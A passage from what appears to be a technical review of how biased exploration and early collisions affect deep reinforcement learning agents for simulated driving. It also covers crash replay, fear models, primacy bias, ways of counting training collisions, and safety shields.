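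These values assume that learning has finished. Deshpande and colleagues copied the weights to the target network every 10,000 steps, so at most 20 times during training. If the target network's outputs start near zero and the main network fits its targets well between copies, the estimated value of standing still is about −1 at first, −1.9 after one copy and −6.5 after nine. A collision ends the episode, so its estimate includes the full −10 immediately. Standing still can therefore look far better than crashing for much of training, and the agent could learn to stall even though correct Q-values would not favour it.

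The risk is greatest near pedestrians. On an empty stretch of road, any movement earns a positive reward at once, so the agent can soon learn to prefer it. The exploration bias may have helped the agent find that reward. But if the bias lasted fewer than ten episodes, it ended before the first copy, when the penalty for not moving still appeared to be only about 1 point.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani, 2021), describes ordinary epsilon-greedy exploration without a bias towards any action. They trained improved versions of the earlier agent for 500,000 steps. These avoided collisions in 97 and 98 percent of 100 test episodes on the training map, and in 96 and 98 percent on unfamiliar maps. Two new agents, which used separate networks for safety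 and speed, had no collisions in either test.

These agents learned to drive without the bias, so not every agent of this kind needs it. The follow-up cannot show whether the bias helped the earlier agent, though, because the training was longer and the reward, the state grid and the strength of the actions had all changed. The collision penalty was now only 4 points, while the penalty for standing still remained 1 point per step. If the discount factor was again 0.9, the single-network agents' total discounted penalty for standing still forever was two and a half times their penalty for a crash, which gave them a stronger incentive to move.

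### A car behind another car

Hafidi and colleagues trained their braking agent to follow a single car that drove at a set speed. A separate network used recorded heart signals to detect whether the driver was drowsy. If so, the simulated car carried out the agent's action half a second late. The agent's state included the speeds, the gap, this drowsiness signal and its own chosen action. Only one of the agent's six actions could set the car in motion, so the reward also encouraged it to set off and discouraged it from standing still.

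For the first 50 episodes, the agent chose acceleration with 80 percent probability, then used standard epsilon-greedy exploration. Hafidi and colleagues explain that epsilon-greedy alone greatly delays learning to accelerate. They also expected early crashes to speed up training by teaching the agent the consequences of risky decisions. The agent also needed experience of braking and coasting, so they did not make it accelerate all the time.

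Their full agent combined double DQN with a *duelling* network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. They compared it with three simpler variants over the first 500 training episodes.

| Variant | Average reward by episode 500 |
|---|---|
| Standard DQN | About 200 |
| Double DQN | About 200 |
| Duelling DQN | About 700 |
| Double and duelling DQN | About 1,500 |

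The last figure is corrected because Hafidi and colleagues probably swapped two values. They give the full agent's minimum reward as about 1,500 and its average as about 500, but a minimum cannot be higher than the average. The full agent improved fastest between episodes 100 and 200, well after the guided phase.

This comparison cannot show what the guided phase contributed. If all four variants had one, the differences between them come from the network design. If only the full agent had one, the effects of the guided phase and the network design cannot be separated. Hafidi and colleagues do not say which is true.

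The finished agent failed only one of the 1,000 test scenarios. When the driver was drowsy, it braked slightly harder to compensate for the delay and kept an average gap of 22.89 metres, compared with 22.90 metres when the driver was not drowsy. It was too close to the car ahead for a total of 0.9 seconds in 30,000 seconds of testing. These are strong results for the complete system, but an agent trained without the guided phase might have done just as well.

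### What causes the early collisions

Hafidi and colleagues write that epsilon-greedy exploration delays "the learning of acceleration, which is the primary cause of early collisions". They could mean that acceleration causes the collisions, or that learning it too late does. The guided phase should lead to more early collisions if acceleration is the cause, but fewer if late learning is.

The set-up strongly favours acceleration as the cause. The only other vehicle is ahead, so nothing can hit a stationary car from behind. The car mostly stands still under uniform draws. The longer the agent takes to learn to accelerate, the later the car will reach the vehicle ahead.

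A rough calculation suggests that nearly all of the 50 guided episodes would end in a collision, while hardly any would with uniform draws. The calculation assumes that full throttle adds 3.5 m/s², full braking removes 9 m/s², and weaker braking removes proportionally less. If the agent accelerates on 80 percent of steps and divides the rest evenly among the other actions, its car accelerates at about 2 m/s² on average. Starting from rest 20 metres behind a car that drives at a steady 10 m/s, it would hit that car after about 12 seconds.

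Learning to accelerate late could cause collisions in other traffic situations. A car that hesitates while joining a motorway or crossing a junction may be hit by a vehicle that has right of way. Hafidi and colleagues' scenario contains no such vehicle. Because they randomised the initial throttle, some of their episodes may start with the car already moving, but even then, failing to accelerate would not make it hit the car ahead.

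They go on to say that the guided phase lets the agent experience crashes and learn from the penalties, which also fits the view that acceleration causes the collisions. Deshpande and colleagues had the same aim when they favoured acceleration. The passage makes sense if the problem is the delay in learning to accelerate, and early collisions are an expected result of solving it. Whether the crashes themselves speed up learning is a separate question.

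In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) set up the task in a way that avoided the problem. The car was already travelling at 10 to 60 km/h when a pedestrian appeared, and the DQN agent could only keep its speed or brake at one of three strengths, so it did not have to learn to set off. Hafidi and colleagues followed this approach of dividing braking into a few fixed strengths. Adding a standing start, however, made acceleration essential and created the need for a remedy such as the guided phase.

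### Problems in the reporting

According to Hafidi and colleagues, training began only once the replay memory contained a million transitions. They do not state the step length, but 0.1 seconds is a reasonable assumption. Chae and colleagues used it, and according to the *Synchrony and time-step* page of the CARLA simulator's documentation, the physics becomes unreliable with longer steps. At that rate, 50 guided episodes lasting the full 30 seconds would produce 15,000 transitions, or 1.5 percent of a million. If every episode ended in a crash after 12 seconds, they would produce only about 6,000.

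The memory would then reach a million transitions only after about 3,300 full episodes, but the full agent's reward had already risen steeply by episode 200. The simulator would have had to run at least 167 steps per second, or one every 6 milliseconds, for the memory to hold a million transitions by then.

Hafidi and colleagues probably confused the replay memory's capacity with the number of transitions needed to start training. They give one million for both and call that figure common practice for the capacity. DQN agents normally start learning much earlier. *Rainbow* (2017), which combined several improvements to DQN, gives 200,000 frames as the standard starting point for Atari games but used 80,000 for its own agent.

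The effect of the guided phase depends on when training began. If the agent really waited for a million transitions, it learned nothing from its crashes during the first 50 episodes. Its Q-values would still have been untrained when standard exploration took over, and with a high ε the car would have begun to stall again. The guided transitions could help only later, when they made up at most about 1.5 percent of each random batch. If training instead began within the first few thousand transitions, the agent could learn from its crashes during the guided phase, as Hafidi and colleagues intended.

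The abstract gives a success rate of 99.99 percent, but one failure in 1,000 scenarios is a success rate of 99.9 percent. Even the lower figure is uncertain because it is based on a single failure. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate extends to about 0.56 percent, or one scenario in 180.

The literature that Hafidi and colleagues cite does not explain why they chose 80 percent and 50 episodes either. For guided exploration, they cite *On the classification of GRBs and their occurrence rates* (Ruffini, Rueda and colleagues, 2016), an astrophysics paper about gamma-ray bursts. This looks like a mistake in the reference list. They may have meant the preference-guided exploration of Huang and colleagues, but that method learns its preferences from Q-values and would not support a fixed bias of 80 percent. They also cite Chae and colleagues for the discount factor of 0.9,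 but the preprint of that study does not give a value.

These problems make the training hard for others to repeat, though they don't suggest that the agent drove badly in the tests. To understand what the guided phase did, readers need to know when learning began.

### An experiment that would isolate the bias

Neither study reports a run with the same agent and uniform random draws. The simplest useful experiment would add such a run to Hafidi and colleagues' car-following task and keep everything else the same, including the network, the reward, the ε schedule and the start of training. Training must start early in the guided phase so that the agent can learn from its first collisions.

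A fuller experiment would also vary the strength and length of the bias.

| Condition | Probability of acceleration in random draws | Length of the guided phase | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform control | 1/6 | None | At rest |
| Biased draws, nine combinations | 1/3, 1/2 or 0.8 | 5,000, 15,000 or 45,000 steps | At rest |
| Moving start | 1/6 | None | In motion |

As in the earlier pseudocode, the guided phase is measured in steps rather than episodes, and every run should have the same total number of steps. The moving-start condition tests whether the agent needs extra practice at accelerating or only some experience of driving. ε should start at 1 and stay high until the longest guided phase is over, so that the bias does not weaken.

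Each condition should use the same set of random seeds for the network's initial weights, the random actions and the traffic. CARLA has supported repeatable traffic since version 0.9.11. According to the release announcement, *What better way to round off the year* (2020), the program controlling the traffic produces identical results when it has a fixed seed and runs in step with the simulation. Shared seeds give two agents the same starting conditions, but their episodes diverge as soon as they act differently, so repeated runs are still needed.

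With ten seeds for each of the eleven conditions, the experiment would take 110 training runs. If each run has 150,000 steps, enough for 500 full episodes, the total is about 460 hours of simulated driving. Several computers could do the runs in parallel.

Logging training collisions would take little extra work. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the simulator's collision detector registers an event whenever the car hits something. One accident can produce several events, so the researchers should count episodes that end in a collision. They should also record the speed at impact and whether the agent's last few actions were random or greedy, to help separate collisions caused by the biased draw from those caused by what the agent had learned.

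The final success rate alone would be a poor measure of the bias. If one condition fails in 0.1 percent of test scenarios and another in 0.2 percent, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference requires about 23,500 scenarios per condition, before allowing for variation between training runs. Differences in learning speed should be easier to detect. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers could pause training, switch exploration off and check whether the car sets off by itself, how often it crashes and what reward it earns. They could then compare how many steps and training collisions each condition needs to reach a fixed standard.

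The runs also have to continue well beyond the guided phase, because differences between agents can appear or disappear later in training. *Rainbow* reports a series of *ablations*, experiments that remove one component from a complete agent and train it again. Without the component that predicts a distribution of rewards, the agent did as well as the full version for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind. The bias could instead give a clear advantage at first that disappears once the control agent has learned to accelerate.

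If the control agent never learns to set off, the task requires the bias or some other remedy. If it sets off later but then drives just as well, the researchers can weigh the training time saved against the additional collisions. And if a probability of 1/3 or 1/2 works as well as 80 percent, a weaker bias could give the same benefit with probably fewer crashes.

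## What early collisions teach and what they distort

Deshpande and colleagues and Hafidi and colleagues both wanted their cars to crash early in training. Their reasoning seems to rest on four premises:

1. The agent must learn that some actions are dangerous.
2. It can learn this only from the penalties for its own crashes.
3. The earlier it receives those penalties, the less training it needs.
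4. What it learns from crashing makes it drive carefully later.

There is good evidence that crash data are useful, but much weaker evidence that the agent has to cause the crashes itself or that crashes should fill its first episodes.

### What crash data add

An agent that always brakes in time does not need an accurate value for accelerating into the car ahead, as long as it ranks braking first. But it also has to rank actions correctly in states just short of a collision, which demonstrations leave out because competent drivers rarely enter them.

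Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, collected collision data on purpose. Their small drone took off indoors, flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and chose another direction. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 environments during 40 hours of flying, or about once every 12.5 seconds. The protective hull was cheap and easy to replace, so they considered the cost of even a serious crash negligible.

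Gandhi and colleagues labelled the camera images from the start of each drone flight as safe for flying straight on, labelled those just before impact as unsafe, and discarded the ones in between. They then trained a neural network to tell the two kinds apart. During a test flight, the program applied the network to the whole camera image and to its left and right parts. If the network classed the way ahead as unsafe, the drone turned towards the side the network rated safer.

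The table gives the average distance flown before a collision. The comparison program estimated the distance to obstacles from a single camera image.

| Test environment | Distance-estimating program | Drone trained on crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass doors | 3.1 m | 27.9 m | 84.0 m |
| Office floor | 14.0 m | 54.0 m | 99.9 m |
| Building entrance | 13.4 m | 42.3 m | 119.6 m |
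| Hall with right-angled turns | 11.6 m | 22.4 m | 70.6 m |
| Narrow corridor | 24.9 m | 115.2 m | 95.7 m |
| Narrow corridor with chairs | 25.5 m | 86.9 m | 69.3 m |

Each average comes from only five flights, and the drone had already crashed in two of the six environments during training. But it flew farther on average than the comparison program in all six, so the crash data were useful.

However, the drone used a classifier rather than Q-learning. Every image from shortly before a crash was labeled directly, whereas Q-learning has to carry a penalty back one step at a time. Gandhi and colleagues also wrote the rule for turning away themselves, so the crashes only had to teach the network when not to fly straight on. A driving agent also has to learn what to do instead.

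### Replaying old crashes

The braking agent of Chae and colleagues had the opposite problem to a stalled car. It started every episode in motion, but collisions were so rare that learning remained unstable. If 1 percent of the transitions in the replay memory are crashes, the chance that a random batch of 32 contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{32} \approx 27.5\%$$

If only 0.1 percent are crashes, the chance falls to about 3 percent.

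Chae and colleagues added a *trauma memory*, which stored up to 1,000 transitions from collisions. At every update, the network trained on 10 of these and 32 from the ordinary memory of 10,000. Total reward per episode settled at a high level after about 2,000 episodes, but it kept fluctuating without the trauma memory. In tests of 10,000 trials per setting, the trained agent avoided every collision when it had more than 1.5 seconds before impact.

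This result supports the view that a DQN has to train on crashes often, but the trauma memory does this by replaying old crashes instead of causing new ones. In the earlier estimate for Hafidi and colleagues' task, each guided episode ended in a crash after about 12 seconds, or 120 transitions, so about 23 percent of batches would contain a crash. With a trauma memory, every batch would contain ten crashes, even if the car crashed much less often. The agent would still need some crashes to fill the memory.

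Replaying crashes this often can make the network overestimate danger if outcomes are partly random. When 1 percent of ordinary transitions are crashes, a batch of 32 contains 0.32 crashes on average, so adding ten makes them about 32 times as common. If an action leads to a crash once in ten tries, and the trauma memory holds the same mix of crashes as the ordinary one, crashes make up 78 percent of the training examples for that action. The network then learns a value that is far too low. The error is small if the trauma memory holds only the final step before impact, when the outcome is no longer in doubt.

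### Learning about danger before contact

A reward can penalise an agent for getting close to an obstacle, before it hits anything. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm, mainly with PPO, to reach a goal behind two pillars. One reward penalised only contact with a pillar, while another also penalised coming within 8 cm of it, more heavily the closer the arm came. Hao tested the policies every 15,000 training steps. With the proximity penalty, the median run was free of collisions from the first test onwards. Without it, the median run took 127,500 steps to become collision-free, and 9 of 30 runs still had collisions when training ended at 150,000 steps.

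A near miss can also teach the agent about danger. Deshpande and colleagues penalised driving too close to pedestrians, and Hafidi and colleagues penalised following too closely, so both agents received warnings before they crashed.

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) went further with one experiment in which collisions carried no penalty, and hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not end the episode. They trained a car in CARLA with soft actor-critic and used *vision-language models*, which process images together with text, to score how safe each scene was. The lower the score, the slower the car had to drive to earn the most reward.

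Removing the penalty made little difference in the tests. The agent completed 50 percent of its routes without the penalty and 57 percent with it, and both versions had 0.20 collisions per route. With only three training runs for each version, the difference in completed routes could be due to chance.

The experiment had no explicit penalty for crashing, but collisions with vehicles still ended the episode. Since the remaining reward was never negative, the agent lost whatever it would have earned afterwards. It also hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists an average of 476 times per training run, and 27 percent of the last 100 episodes included at least one such collision. The agent could do without an explicit penalty because the vision-language models supplied information about danger that they had learned elsewhere.

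### Many crashes, few escapes

If the agent crashes early because it mostly accelerates, the replay memory contains many crashes but few successful escapes. Suppose the car must brake five times in a row to avoid the vehicle ahead. Under the 80 percent acceleration rule with ε = 1, it brakes with probability 0.16 at each step, so it completes the manoeuvre with probability 0.16⁵, or about once in 10,000 tries. The table shows how many of 10,000 approaches include at least a given number of consecutive brakes.

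| Consecutive brakes | Uniform draws | 80 percent acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,667 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 4,444 | 256 |
| 3 | 2,963 | 41 |
| 4 | 1,975 | 7 |
| 5 | 1,317 | 1 |

Q-learning can learn the whole manoeuvre from partial trajectories, but if examples of the late stages are missing, errors in the value estimates for those stages spread to earlier ones through the maximum in the Bellman target.

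On the illustrative scale from the first section, each step too close to the car ahead gives a reward of −1 and a collision gives −100. Suppose braking five times brings the car to safety, while any other action leads straight to a collision. With γ = 0.9, the correct value of the first brake is about −4.1. Now suppose the memory contains no examples from beyond the second brake. Most of the examples at similar distances are crashes, and the network estimates −90 for all six actions in the state after the second brake. The maximum is therefore −90, so the target for the second brake is −1 + 0.9 × (−90) = −82, and the target for the first is −1 + 0.9 × (−82) ≈ −75.

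Braking still scores better than crashing immediately, so the agent would brake. The error matters one step earlier, where the target for the action that brings the car into this situation is about −68 instead of about −4.7. The agent learns that approaching another car is nearly as bad as hitting it, and may prefer to stay far back or not to set off at all. Such underestimates tend to last, because the agent avoids the experience that would correct them. Overly pessimistic value estimates can also make the PPO agents in GPUDrive freeze.

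Escapes become less rare as ε falls, provided the network ranks braking first at each stage. Even with the biased draw, the car would complete the five brakes on 6.6 percent of approaches at ε = 0.5 and on 64 percent at ε = 0.1. A short guided phase should therefore do limited harm if the car keeps approaching other vehicles afterwards.

An agent sometimes stands still because of its reward, not because its value estimates are too pessimistic. In the *DriveVLM-RL* study, Huang and colleagues also trained a soft actor-critic agent whose reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. In tests it averaged 0.45 km/h and completed no routes. The reward was at fault, because no policy can score better under it than standing still.

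### When a crash ends the episode

Early crashes also shorten episodes, so the agent gains less experience from each. If the agent loses points at every further step, crashing can become worthwhile because it ends the episode, as with the constant step penalty discussed earlier. This may explain why the PPO policy without the proximity penalty came to collide every time in Hao's preliminary runs, where every collision ended the episode. In the main experiments, where collisions no longer ended the episode, the agent lost 0.05 points plus the distance to the goal in metres at each step, and 0.2 points for contact. If the preliminary runs used similar values, the penalty for a collision was no larger than the penalty for four further steps.

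In *SEA-Nav*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used collisions to give a four-legged robot more practice at avoiding them. They trained the robot with PPO to cross cluttered rooms in simulation. When a collision ended an episode, the simulator usually restored the robot's position and velocity from about two seconds earlier, so it could retry the manoeuvre without first repeating the whole route. These restarts provide the attempts at avoidance that a strong bias towards acceleration leaves out.

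| Result in the hardest rooms | With restarts | Without restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 90% | 83% |
| Collided at least once | 5% | 8% |
| Ran out of time | 5% | 9% |

Each column summarises 300 test trials. The difference in collisions, 15 trials against 24, could be due to chance, but the higher success rate is harder to attribute to chance. Both versions always succeeded in the easiest rooms. Q-learning could use such restarts too, because its target for a transition does not depend on how the robot reached the state.

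Chen and colleagues also trained the robot to reach the goal first and then focused more on collisions, the opposite order to a crash-heavy guided phase. At first, a collision ended the episode with a probability of 10 percent, so the robot could usually continue. This probability rose to 50 percent as the robot reached the goal more often. Their comparison removed the restarts and this schedule together, so it does not show how much the order contributed.

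The drone experiment followed a similar order. After the first round of random flights, Gandhi and colleagues let the drone fly with its trained policy and collected more crashes. These crashes happened only where the policy failed, so the new data showed what the drone still had to learn. By contrast, a car that crashes because its random actions favour acceleration mostly repeats the same simple mistake.

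### Overfitting to the first episodes

Crashes in the first episodes can also have too much influence on the network. If the agent trains on one random batch of 32 per step and discards nothing, then by step T it has drawn a transition stored at step i about 32 ln(T/i) times. By step 100,000, it has drawn a transition from step 1,000 about 147 times, but one from step 50,000 only about 22 times.

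In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe *primacy bias*, a tendency to overfit early experience that damages later learning. In an extreme test, a soft actor-critic agent collected 100 data points for a simulated running robot and then updated its networks 100,000 times on them. The agent had still not recovered after nearly a million more data points.

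A second experiment tested whether poor performance came from bad data or from a failure to learn. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new agent that started with the first one's stored experience quickly approached the best possible performance. The first agent had collected useful data but could no longer learn from them.

Nikishin and colleagues reset the last layers of the network at regular intervals but kept the replay memory. They tested this on 26 Atari games with SPR, a descendant of Rainbow, resetting only the final layer every 20,000 steps. The average score across the middle half of the results rose by 26 percent. Resets also helped soft actor-critic and another continuous-control method, but emptying the replay memory as well seriously hurt performance. Agents that made many updates per step benefited most, so a DQN that makes only one may gain less.

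The explanation for these results has since changed. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers now favour causes they can measure inside the network, such as "dead" neurons, growing weights and a shrinking variety of internal features. If these causes are the right ones, early crashes may do no more harm than other early experience, and the amount of training on a small data set may matter more than its content.

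A designer who suspects such damage could reset the network's last layer when the guided phase ends and keep the recorded crashes. The network would then have to relearn from stored experience how to start moving and when to brake.

### Forgetting the crashes

A DQN can also forget its early crashes. If 50 of the million transitions in its replay memory are crashes, about one batch in 625 contains a crash. Once the memory is full, new transitions overwrite the oldest, and if the agent is driving well by then, few of the new ones are crashes.

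*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows that a DQN can learn to avoid a failure and later repeat it. In a simple game, a player moves left or right on a hill and receives more reward the higher it stands, but the game ends if it goes over the edge at the top. The DQN quickly learned to stop short of the edge. As training continued and falls became rare, it switched to always moving right and fell off again. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the DQN also kept failing at a steady rate.

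They added a second network, the *fear model*, which estimates the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states from separate memories, so the dangerous ones remain available even if the agent has not failed for a long time. The agent subtracts the estimate from its target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

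The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the worked example, the target for accelerating from state A into the dangerous state B was 1.7 after the crash. With F(B) = 0.9 and λ = 40, the value Lipton and colleagues used in the hill game, the target falls to 1.7 − 36 = −34.3. This happens at once, even if the six action values in B have not all fallen yet. But the penalty also applies if braking in B would have saved the car.

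In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the pole task, a fear model that looked only five steps ahead often gave its warning too late for the agent to recover, so Lipton and colleagues extended the warning period to 20 steps. The fear model increased the score on the Atari games *Asteroids* and *Seaquest*. It also reduced the number of lives lost on *Asteroids* but left that number about the same on *Seaquest*. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) takes up the idea of a fear-based reward and draws on the biology of fear.

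Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophes from memory more often, as a trauma memory does, and found no improvement over the ordinary DQN. This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' results, but a difference between the tasks may explain it. Every braking episode began with a pedestrian five seconds ahead, so the ordinary memory always contained approaches to a possible collision. In the hill game, a successful player may stay away from the edge for a long time, and replaying only the final fall does little to correct the values of the steps that lead to it.

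A DQN can lose information about danger even while its test results stay good. *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) studied *critical states*, in which the choice of action strongly affects the outcome, and measured criticality by the variance of the Q-values across actions. If accelerating has a value of −100 because it led to a crash, and the other five actions each have a value of −5, the variance is about 1,250. If the effect of the crash on the network fades and the value of accelerating drifts up to −5, the variance falls to zero.

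Ten DQN agents were trained in a maze with a narrow gap between two cliffs. Five lowered ε on a fixed exponential schedule, and five lowered it only when their average reward reached a new best. Both groups earned similar rewards by the end, but the agents on the fixed schedule lost the large differences between Q-values in and around the gap. They had visited the gap about as often as the other agents and had more often chosen moves that led over a cliff, so the extra fatal mistakes early in training evidently did not preserve those differences.

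Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues tested the agents in four dangerous traffic situations in a simulated motorway task. With the fixed schedule, the variance rose until about episode 1,000 and then fell in all four situations, although the reward kept improving. With the adaptive schedule, the variance fell in only one. They caution that high variance can also reflect uncertain estimates, so it is an imperfect measure of what an agent has learned about danger. Still, the results suggest that a few early crashes are not enough unless the agent keeps them in memory or continues to explore dangerous states.

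### From avoiding contact to driving carefully

An agent that has learned not to crash may still leave little room for error. If only contact is penalised, passing an obstacle at one millimetre is no worse than passing it at one metre, and if the reward also penalises time, the shortest path without contact is best. Hao trained a robot arm around pillars with a radius of 3 cm and then tested it with pillars of up to 5.5 cm. The arm could not sense the pillars and had to learn their usual position through the reward.

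| Reward during training | Smallest gap to a pillar | Safe success, 3 cm pillars | Safe success, 5.5 cm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Contact penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Contact penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Contact penalty of 0.2 and proximity penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Multiplying the contact penalty by 25 hardly changed the gap, and multiplying it by 50 widened the gap in only a few runs. The proximity penalty produced a wide gap and made the path about 19 percent longer. Soft actor-critic and TD3, another off-policy method, gave similar results. Without the proximity penalty, giving the policy the position and distance of the pillars did not help much, and the policy still collided in 83 percent of tests with the widest pillars. The simulated arm could pass through a pillar, so these figures probably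 exaggerate how likely a policy is to hit a solid obstacle.

A car must therefore learn a safe following distance from the reward as well as from experience of crashing. The penalties for driving too close may explain more of the careful driving in the two acceleration-biased studies than the early collisions do. Chae and colleagues built the safety margin into the definition of a collision by counting one whenever the car came within three metres of a crossing pedestrian. The trained car usually stopped about five metres away.

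## Counting and limiting collisions during training

A training collision in a simulator requires only a reset and some computing time, but on a road it can injure people and destroy the vehicle. Both studies that favoured acceleration ran only in simulation. The physical evidence on collisions during training comes from smaller machines, such as Gandhi and colleagues' drone and the quadrotor and model car discussed below. When Li and colleagues trained on a real vehicle, a person overrode its dangerous actions.

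### What to count

The *collision rate* is the share of episodes that end in a collision, which indicates how dangerous the agent is at a given stage of training. The *cumulative count* is the number of collisions until the agent reaches a target performance, such as fewer than one collision in 100 test episodes. *Severity* depends on the speed at impact. The *test collision rate* is the collision rate of the finished agent with exploration switched off.

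The cumulative count is usually the most useful of these for comparing two exploration schedules, because it includes collisions in the extra episodes a slow learner needs. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures the point in training by which 90 percent of all safety violations had occurred.

A simple collision count gives a minor bump the same weight as a severe crash. In the earlier estimate for Hafidi and colleagues' task, the guided car hits the car ahead at a closing speed of about 13 m/s. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so that crash releases roughly 40 times as much energy as one at 2 m/s.

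Researchers also need to record how much and how fast the car drove, because a car can avoid collisions by slowing down or stopping. In *BXRL* (2026), a PPO agent on a simulated highway first avoided collisions by slowing down and keeping to the rightmost lane. Its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37 in the first million steps and to 0.85 by the fourth million. It then learned to speed up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the extra penalties. In *SAFER* (2026), a driving system's collisions per 100 km fell after a round of retraining, from 8.8 to 5.5 with pedestrians and from 20.6 to 16.0 with vehicles, but the share of episodes in which the car got stuck rose from 6.6 to 11.0 percent.

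Reward cannot replace a count of collisions. In one grid task in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a PPO agent reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into lava throughout training.

Published counts can omit collisions that a guided phase causes. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that drones controlled by deep Q-learning always kept their safety distance "after convergence", which does not cover any collisions earlier in training. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) counts collisions and off-road events in simulated driving separately for training and for 2,000 test runs, but its training count excludes the first 5,120 of 512,000 steps. At the earlier estimate of one crash every 120 steps, a guided phase would cause about 43 collisions in those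 excluded steps, and the count would miss them all.

### When more early crashes mean fewer in total

A biased agent can have far more collisions in its early episodes and still have fewer total collisions by the time it reaches the target performance. The numbers in this table are invented, and all three agents reach the same target.

| Agent | Early phase | Later phase | Episodes | Collisions |
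|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased exploration | 50 episodes at 90% | 200 episodes at 30% | 250 | 45 + 60 = 105 |
| Uniform exploration | 1,000 episodes at 2% | 300 episodes at 30% | 1,300 | 20 + 90 = 110 |
| Uniform, shorter stall | 500 episodes at 2% | 300 episodes at 30% | 800 | 10 + 90 = 100 |

The biased agent's early collision rate is 45 times the uniform agent's, but it has five fewer collisions in total. If the uniform agent stalls for 500 episodes instead of 1,000, the biased agent has the higher total. The totals are equal if the uniform agent stalls for 750 episodes.

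A stalled car rarely crashes, so a long stall adds few collisions. The biased agent comes out ahead mainly because it needs 100 fewer episodes in the later phase, which saves 30 crashes and outweighs the 25 it adds early on. If both agents needed 300 later episodes, the biased agent would have 135 collisions. In general, the bias lowers the total only if

$$\text{extra early collisions} < \text{later episodes saved} \times \text{later collision rate}$$

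Neither Deshpande and colleagues nor Hafidi and colleagues measured how many later episodes their bias saved, if any.

Weighting crashes by severity can also reverse the result. Suppose the guided crashes happen at 12 m/s and all others at 6 m/s. Each guided crash then releases four times as much energy, so the biased agent's crashes release as much energy in total as 240 of the slower ones (4 × 45 + 60), compared with 110 for the uniform agent.

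In a simulator, the number of episodes probably matters more than the number of collisions, and the biased agent needs less than a third of the episodes even in the reversed case. On a physical car, 100 collisions would be as unacceptable as 110, so the designer has to prevent most of them by other means.

### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A *shield* is a program that stands between the agent and its environment and stops actions that could lead to harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two types. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces only unsafe choices.

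Both need a written safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. Before training, an algorithm combines the two into a game between the agent and the environment. It finds all states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to such states. In one example, the agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to six litres can flow in and possibly none flow out. To prevent an overflow, the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

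Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded a DQN agent that steered a simulated car around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car, whose crashes they don't count, was still hitting walls at the end of the experiment. The car moved at a constant speed and the agent chose only among eight headings, so the result doesn't show how a shield would affect an agent that has to learn to start moving.

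The guarantee holds only if the real environment stays within the simplified model. If it does, a tabular Q-learning agent can still converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form an ordinary learning task with fewer actions. This requires that the agent can observe whatever the shield's decisions depend on and that the rule for replacing actions stays the same.

### A shield based on braking distance

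A simple shield for the car with six actions could allow an action only if the car can still stop afterwards. Suppose the car ahead is stationary, full braking removes b = 9 m/s² and full throttle adds 3.5 m/s², as in the earlier estimate. The shield calculates the speed v′ and gap d′ after one step of 0.1 seconds and allows the action if

$$d' - \frac{v'^2}{2b} \ge 1\ \text{metre}$$

The fraction is the distance the car needs to stop from speed v′. The table gives the smallest gap at which the shield allows each action.

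| Current speed | Accelerate | Coast | Brake fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.1 m | 2.9 m | 2.4 m |
| 10 m/s | 8.0 m | 7.6 m | 6.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 26.0 m | 25.2 m | 23.2 m |

On a clear road the shield changes nothing, and a biased agent sets off as quickly as before. At 10 m/s and a gap of 7.8 metres, the shield blocks acceleration but still allows coasting and all four levels of braking. Under the 80 percent rule, each of those five actions had a probability of 4 percent. A preemptive shield removes acceleration and raises each to 20 percent, so the car brakes with probability 80 percent instead of 16. At a gap of 7.0 metres, only the two strongest levels of braking remain. The shield therefore gives the agent examples of braking near another car that it would otherwise miss under a strong bias towards acceleration.

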